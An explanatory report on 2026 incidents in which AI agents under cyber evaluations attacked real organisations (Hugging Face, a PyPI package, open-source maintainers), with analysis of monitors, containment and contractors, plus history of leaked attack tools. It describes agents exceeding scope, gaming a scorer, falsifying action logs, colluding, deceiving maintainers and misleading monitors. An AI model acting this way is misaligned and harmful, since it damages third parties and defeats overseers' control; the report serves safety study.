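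The figure of 198 may also understate the problem. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. One explanation for the gap is that OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was right, so a model could have "solved" some impossible tasks another way.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, although 89 also mentioned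 solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model sorted these reasons and the reviewers did not check its work closely, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents were after the test solutions, but its August summary agrees with this pattern.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so any of these agents could have submitted its flag on the first evening and passed.

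Training had probably made such behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied the program and received a reward for success. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The agents also took direction from one another, though their written reasoning often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. The reviewers searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six. None of these agents alerted anyone,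 and some noted in their reasoning that they had no obvious way to do so.

A test designer could address that last point with little effort by giving agents a way to report a broken task and stop without penalty. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying impossible tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and denied outbound access to every run in the affected environment. It later removed the package service from that environment. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the runs of this model family and locked down the weights, the learned parameters that make up a model. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy from the same family. JFrog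 issued fixes, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes.

The longer-term plan assumes that agents will sometimes break through a layer. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which isolate it from the host computer more strongly than containers do. It is also surrounded by two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster of machines, so an agent that defeats the first still faces the second. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such runs can reach. This addresses the weakness that the July repairs left in place, provided that no service behind both sets of controls still has its own way out.

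Monitors now read the reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in every training run and evaluation that uses tools. They page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

This rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the responders established that the activity was real and let it continue. It would also have helped on 19 July if it had covered that day's alert, because a pause would have been due by about 12:35, two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Its weakness is that a person still has to respond and decide. In August OpenAI was still building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers, and a tool to halt a whole category of tests at once.

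OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even when they were trying to falsify the record of their actions. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is a better guide to how they would handle a repeat of the July incident than to how they would handle something new. A day's warning might also have come too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents took over almost two days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

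The record of an agent's actions is a weaker basis for monitoring. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate this record affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their commands or the results. All of these falsifications were small and obvious trials. The two findings are compatible if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the reviewers. If they use the same one, a more careful agent might hide a command from the monitors.

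In preliminary results, OpenAI also found that its usual product instructions and supporting software could make these models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But evaluators remove such safeguards on purpose to see what a model can do, so their tests lack this protection. Evaluators could keep an instruction to stay inside the test while leaving the cyber classifiers off, though it would be worth measuring whether that lowers a model's score.

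OpenAI still ranks the intrusion as the most severe case it has found, but no longer treats it mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page the company has kept updating, now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI's new response plan therefore involves alignment staff as well as security staff, and sets out who may stop a test and who may approve a restart. The company also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

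### What the outside review could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice with more data, which led them to revise their report substantially. Their work is the best evidence on what the agents did and why. They did not assess the remedies, because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave out the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans. The estimate of a day's warning therefore depends only on OpenAI's own account.

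The review had other limits. It covered almost nothing before 7 July or after 13 July, so it did not examine the May warnings or the reuse of leftover material on 19 July. The reviewers could not run the research model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of words long, although agents running that same model had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the reviewers say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some editing choices because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

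Outside the review, Forlini (2026) criticized OpenAI's own account in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. She judged the company's monitoring inadequate and its report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, and objected that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe part of those instructions. They say the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified vulnerability and that success by any other route would count as failure. This rule seems to have added to the agents' preoccupation with the scorer.

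Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Agents found a new way through the package service less than two days after OpenAI had rebuilt it, which supports the researchers' view. But OpenAI had restarted the tests with the same weak design, so the episode does not show that containment is hopeless. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

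The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review future inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. In this case, that would have let someone other than OpenAI test whether training caused the behaviour and whether the new monitors catch it. Such access still depends on the company's consent. Alabama's attorney general instead sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

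## Tests connected to the internet by mistake or by design

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It found that its Claude models had also attacked real organisations, without having to break out of their test environments. The environments, built by the contractor Irregular, had working internet access, although Anthropic had told the models they had none. OpenAI, Meta and Google later confirmed that they had also had incidents in Irregular's tests. Britain's AISI had a similar incident that July, but AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose.

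### What Anthropic found in its records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents, involving six runs and three real organisations. Anthropic could at first contact only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

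Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional company. The models had their usual safety training but ran without cyber classifiers. Anthropic had set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

The worst damage occurred because a fictional company in a test had almost the same name as a real one. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its simulated target, looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company, and found the real company. The model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's live data, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

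Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, tried to win its exercise by getting the fictional company to install a malicious software package. It published the package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Opening an account took up much of the run, and at one point the model looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

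The third incident involved an internal research model whose target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Runs in these incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a long run could outlast its target. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses for a replacement and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It explained on 9 September that the AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts in its July review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In one of these, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. The model identified the task as impossible and tried to abort, but Anthropic had misconfigured the abort command. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into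 a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model reached its limit for generating text.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of them to a Claude model for review. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the July search provided, although it depends on one Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models did.

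### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had also mistaken a real website for a fictional target of the same name. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used administrator credentials for the site. Irregular's investigation had found no effects beyond the site's data.

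Meta confirmed a similar incident the next day. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal environment. A spokesperson for Irregular, Meta's contractor, called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In a letter of 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester questioned Meta's containment, its ability to detect unusual behaviour as it happens, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

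In May, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies, also during a test by Irregular. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of the breaches at the end of July. Google disclosed nothing until 18 September, when it confirmed the breaches after The Wall Street Journal had contacted it. In press reports quoted by Willison (2026), Google said it had seen no need for public disclosure because the models caused no harm and stopped each time they determined that a company was real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information.

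Google's silence probably didn't delay other developers much, since Anthropic was about to publish its own findings. But for seven weeks it left the public with an incomplete count of the companies that models had broken into during Irregular's tests.

### One supplier, several laboratories

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) pointed out that Irregular had become a shared point of failure for several competing developers. The arrangement also had an advantage, because Irregular could warn its other customers within days of Anthropic finding the problem. OpenAI chose to continue its partnership with Irregular.

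Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on how a fictional name used in a test matched a real domain. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers normally check that fictional names are not in use, but they missed this little-known domain. They had given the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed there. The real site lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could break into it easily. Irregular therefore thinks the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model.

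Irregular also attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic's first three incidents each came from a different fictional scenario, and the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. A shared name explains the attacks by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, but not the PyPI package or the search for a replacement target. The common factor was the open connection, so a better name would have prevented only some of the attacks. Irregular acknowledges that most of the issues it found were due to internet access controls.

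It is less clear why the connection was open. According to Anthropic's July report, the causes were a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither knew about. The first lesson Irregular lists is to communicate more clearly about how each test is set up. Irregular may have provided internet access in some environments while its customers assumed it had not. The published accounts do not include the test specifications that would settle this.

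According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Outsiders cannot check this figure because the company gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of simulations. Anthropic's July count of six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with it, but that total may include tests Irregular was not involved in.

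Even an accurate figure would not be very reassuring, because Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. Suppose that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack on a real system, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one such attack in 10,000 runs is then:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Irregular argues that these attacks are hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, and ordinary security tools flag the legitimate attacks too. That is a good reason not to rely on software that judges whether an action looks malicious. There is a simpler check for a test that is supposed to be sealed, because any successful connection to a public address means something is wrong, whatever the model is doing. Anthropic used public addresses as one of the signs in the first stage of its larger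 search.

The company defends internet access mainly as a way to make tests realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model would let them do, and its developer may then release it with too few safeguards. This is a serious argument for tests that include the internet by design. It does little to justify internet access in the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the models had been told there was no connection and the developers had not planned to measure what the models would do with one.

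### The UK institute's open connection

AISI's July test is a better case for judging the realism argument. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs using seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools and work under conditions close to a capable human attacker's. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers.

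AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The number of runs is a better guide than the number of actions, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

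That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

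One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. Separate sandboxes did not keep the runs apart because agents could leave messages for one another on a public website.

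People outside AISI stopped the most serious attack. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access, according to the diagram. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

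AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. The sandbox was meant to protect AISI's own network and did not protect anyone else.

The institute had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker, and it admits it was too slow to revisit that judgement. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It now plans to add them to its cyber ranges, require a justification for any internet access, and monitor tests as they run.

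A test can be realistic without unrestricted internet access. If agents need the internet mainly to download tools, testers can install the tools beforehand or allow downloads from a short list of sites. Even limited downloads need care, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service. Some tests would be less realistic under these limits, particularly those that measure whether a model can research a target or deceive the target's staff. Testers could study those abilities with simulated websites and consenting participants, but this would take more work and the setting would be less convincing.

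### Faulty tests or faulty models

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings around the model. Anthropic had told the models that there was no internet, and realistic tests are supposed to contain realistic-looking targets. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

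By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that interpretation and attributed the behaviour to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection. It called the first biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It called the second recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the output from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real in its reasoning.

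They also replayed the run from chosen moments after editing what the model could see. In replays that began just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs of a real network raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

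Opus 4.7, by contrast, generally accepted that the company was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It engaged with the real site in about 69% of unedited replays, and evidence that the business was genuine made almost no difference. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was limited to reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

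The research model's decision to stop was poor evidence of good judgement. When researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when they gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 incident also suggests that a working way to quit would help, since that model had tried to give up eight times.

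These experiments are limited because Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results and began the replays partway through runs that were already going wrong. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements, but calls that evidence weak. The comparisons between edited and unedited replays are more persuasive, because an error in the classifier would probably affect both.

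AISI's incident is separate evidence that a false statement about the internet was not the whole cause. The published accounts of its test mention no such statement. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but Mythos 5 still targeted real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, yet agents behaved the same way in runs where they had what they needed.

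The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, but a model that behaves this way remains a risk wherever it has a real connection.

Training may explain why Mythos 5 was unusually bad. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable, even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. It later trained a copy from a midway point with more such exercises. The copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

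### How the newer models behaved

Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise to test whether later models had the same faults. The only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

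Anthropic warns against taking these rates literally. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is uncertain what they would do on the real internet.

Opus 4.7, an older model that had attacked a real company in four runs, scored 22% in the simulation, lower than either of the newer models. The results show that Mythos 5 was an outlier and that its successor is better. But they don't establish that Anthropic's newest models are safer than all its earlier ones, or that a model with a low score won't attack real companies.

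Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which block actions before they happen, caught them reliably. An older system that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's reasoning was misleading, unlike the frank reasoning of OpenAI's agents, so a monitor also needs to judge actions and network traffic separately from the reasoning.

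### Checking the contractors

Before July, Anthropic's security work had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the incidents, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

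Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Before the real test begins, they should have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. It should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is none. A live monitor should end any run that leaves its scope. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

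Verifying the connection would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. The other measures have gaps. For example, testers must confirm beforehand that a task is solvable, but two of the models lost their targets partway through a run. Handling that would require continuous checks on the target and a working way to exit the run.

Written limits may also lose their effect over a long run. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope right before a harmful action, it stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Limits stated at the beginning might work better, since they could keep a model from starting toward a harmful action. But the PyPI run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so testers should not depend on opening instructions alone.

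The practices are commitments to a customer, and the published list does not include independent inspection. OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, approves internet access and learns of incidents. Irregular has promised a white paper on safe testing, and OpenAI said it would contribute. Shared standards would help a contractor that serves several developers, but someone would still have to check that the contractor follows them.

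METR is the most likely source of an outside account of the incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from before and after them and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR had published no findings on the incidents by early December. AISI also intends to have METR review its case.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had a different purpose and much less access. It was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. The review can't confirm or refute Anthropic's explanation of what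 its models did.

METR also tests AI agents, so it has had to examine its own records. On 31 August it announced that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and it promised a more detailed update (METR, 2026). An initial scan can miss an incident, as Anthropic's first one did.

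## Earlier attack tools that were stolen or pirated: EternalBlue, FireEye and Cobalt Strike

Attacks produced in a sealed test still have to be stored securely afterward, and owners of earlier attack tools sometimes failed to keep them safe. Hackers published EternalBlue, an exploit attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA), and others used it in two of the most expensive cyberattacks on record. A foreign government stole red team tools from the security company FireEye. Criminals pirated Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for simulating attacks, for years before its owner went to court.

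### The EternalBlue leak

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It needed no password and no action by the user, so malware built on it could copy itself from machine to machine. The NSA has never publicly acknowledged the exploit, but The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the exploit had been stolen.

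A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun releasing the agency's tools in August 2016. Nobody has publicly established how it got them. Microsoft's patch came out a month before the group published EternalBlue:

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft patches supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
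| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

The March update already protected against EternalBlue when the exploit leaked, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry, ransomware that the US and British governments attribute to North Korea, hit about 200,000 victims in 150 countries by Europol's early count. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported that every infected health organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported Windows. Microsoft released a free patch for the unsupported versions only after the attack began.

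Luck limited the damage from WannaCry, which tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address on the first day, which halted most of the spread.

NotPetya, destructive software disguised as ransomware, had no kill switch. The US and British governments blame the Russian military for it. It entered companies through a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside their networks using leaked NSA exploits and stolen passwords. It could use passwords stolen from one unpatched computer to infect patched ones on the same network.

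The British health department estimated that WannaCry cost the health service in England £92 million. The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide cost is $10 billion, which Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired. When the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers in 2020, it said that three victims alone had lost nearly $1 billion to NotPetya. EternalBlue cannot account for all of these losses, since NotPetya had other ways to spread.

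### Whether governments should stockpile flaws

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of missiles from the US military. He argued that governments should report the flaws they find to software makers instead of stockpiling them.

Defenders of stockpiling answer that the flaws yield intelligence a government cannot get otherwise, and that rival states would keep theirs anyway. They also argue that reporting a flaw protects the public only if someone else would have found it. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often that happens. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public bug records and estimated 15 to 20%.

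The gap between these estimates matters a great deal over the five years for which the NSA reportedly kept EternalBlue. If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw in that time is:

1 − (1 − 0.057)^5 ≈ 25%, or 1 − (1 − 0.15)^5 ≈ 56%

Neither estimate includes the risk of theft, which is how EternalBlue reached the public, or the risk that a victim copies the tool used against it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that others have linked to China, had used variants of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the leak that made EternalBlue public. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them from traffic it captured during an NSA attack.

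AI probably weakens the case for stockpiling software flaws, because if several groups can have models read the same code, each is more likely to find what the others have found. The US government uses its vulnerabilities equities process to weigh whether its own agencies should disclose a flaw or keep it secret, but most owners of automated red teaming systems have no intelligence mission that would require secrecy. They can report each flaw as soon as the system proves it, so an exploit stolen later is more likely to target a flaw that has already been patched.

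### FireEye's detection rules

FireEye announced on 8 December 2020 that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen tools its red team used to test customers' defences. Five days later it disclosed that the attacker had got in through a compromised update to SolarWinds' network management software, which had also exposed many other organisations. The US government later attributed that campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

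The tools stolen from FireEye ranged from simple scripts to complete attack frameworks. Some were already public, and none contained a zero-day exploit. When FireEye announced the theft, it published more than 300 free detection rules and a list of 16 known vulnerabilities for organisations to patch first.

A detection rule describes a trace that a tool leaves, such as a distinctive pattern in a file or in network traffic, so that security software can recognise the tool. The tool's owner is in the best position to write one because it has the source code and can check that the rule catches the tool without flagging ordinary software. An outsider must first obtain a copy of the tool.

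The rules were useful because a patch protects only the people who install it. Soon after the theft, the security company Qualys found about 7.5 million unpatched instances of the listed flaws on its customers' machines. Nearly all involved eight flaws in Microsoft products that already had patches.

FireEye said at the time that it had seen no sign of anyone using the stolen tools. This is only weak evidence that the rules deterred anyone, because spies who could tamper with SolarWinds' updates may have had little need for a testing company's tools. The stolen tools also contained no zero-days, which made the theft less dangerous from the start. But the rules were free to the public and gave defenders something to act on from the first day.

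Any owner of a stockpile can prepare the same response. When it finishes a tool, it can write and test a detection rule, then store the rule where a thief who reaches the tools cannot delete it. It can also decide in advance who may publish the rules, so that executives do not have to decide during a crisis. EternalBlue was public for four weeks before WannaCry, which would have been enough time for many organisations to install rules released on the day of the leak.

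The preparation depends on what is in the store. If it holds an exploit for an unpatched flaw, the owner needs to have already reported the flaw to the software maker. If it holds captured passwords and keys, the owner needs a list of whom to call and how to cancel them. A developer that stores jailbreaks can train its filters on them. Automated red teaming systems could make much of this easier, since they already record what each attack did. After a successful run, the system could draft a detection rule and test it by repeating the attack.

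Publishing the detection rules lets the thief see what to change and makes the owner's tools easier to spot in later tests. FireEye accepted the second drawback. The first has become more serious because an AI model can now rewrite a tool in minutes, so rules based on an attacker's behavior should last longer than rules based on a tool's code.

### The piracy of Cobalt Strike

Security testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. It keeps a hidden connection to compromised computers and lets the tester control them from outside. Raphael Mudge released it in 2012, and the company now called Fortra bought it in 2020. Fortra vets its customers, but criminals obtained copies, removed the licence checks and shared the altered copies.

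The vetting still had some value. In November 2022 Google reported finding 34 pirated releases and published detection rules for them. The pirated copies were usually at least one release behind the current product, so the rules could target old releases without flagging paying customers' tests.

Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, went to court alongside Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share security information. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed them to disrupt the servers that criminals were using to run pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Their case relied partly on copyright, because the criminals had altered and abused Fortra's and Microsoft's code. Microsoft linked ransomware associated with the pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on health organisations in over 19 countries.

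In the last week of June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus, in which investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. According to Europol, 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week.

In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it observed had fallen by 80% over two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between finding a pirated copy and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks elsewhere.

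These figures come from the product's owner, which published no underlying counts, and they cover only the copies it could see. They are also weak evidence about total crime, since attackers could switch to other products. Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that criminals were adopting Sliver, an open-source alternative. Still, a fall of that size suggests that persistent enforcement can make a tool less attractive, even after it has circulated freely for years.

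### Metasploit and the case for openness

Metasploit's code was open from the start, so there was never a pirated edition to suppress. HD Moore released it in 2003 as a framework for running exploits, and contributors have added to it ever since. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept the core free.

Supporters of openness argue that serious attackers will build or buy such tools anyway, and that secrecy mostly hurts defenders. An administrator can run a public exploit against their own network to find machines that are still vulnerable. Security companies can study the code without waiting for someone to steal it, and students can learn how attacks work. The framework's version of EternalBlue was released in May 2017, days after WannaCry, when attackers already had the exploit and administrators needed to check their machines for the flaw.

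The main objection to publishing an exploit is that it also helps people who could not have written it. How much it helps them depends on timing. Once most users have patched the flaw, defenders learn a lot from the exploit and attackers gain little, but on the day of disclosure attackers may gain more than defenders.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that AI agents upset this bargain. Metasploit widened access to exploits, but people curated its collection and an operator chose each target. An AI agent chooses its own actions, has less predictable effects and takes less skill to run. Older tools sometimes had one of these properties, but other limits kept them manageable, whereas an agent has all three.

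Coordinated disclosure fits agents badly for a related reason. A developer who has written a single exploit can wait for the affected company to issue a patch before publishing, but one whose agent can attack almost anything has nobody in particular to warn. The agent's abilities can also grow after release, since users can connect it to a newer model without asking the developer, whereas an exploit like EternalBlue becomes less useful as people patch their machines. Happe and colleagues cite Cochise, a research prototype whose reported performance rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models.

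### Criminal use of open-source AI tools

The evidence that criminals use such frameworks has become much stronger since 2025. In an early case, HexStrike AI, the evidence was criminals' own claims. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company Check Point found forum users who said they had used the tool to exploit three flaws Citrix had disclosed the week before. Some were offering apparently vulnerable systems to others, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

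The evidence that attackers have used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source testing platform from a Chinese developer, is stronger. Amazon reported in February 2026 that an attacker using commercial AI services had compromised more than 600 Fortinet security appliances in 55 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Team Cymru then found CyberStrikeAI running at an internet address the attacker had used to scan for targets. The shared address links the platform to the campaign but does not show how much the attacker used it.

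CyberStrikeAI appeared again in October. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes records that the security company TrendAI found on an exposed server. The records covered at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and included a report on each in the same format. TrendAI calls this "validation activity", so the organisations were not necessarily all broken into.

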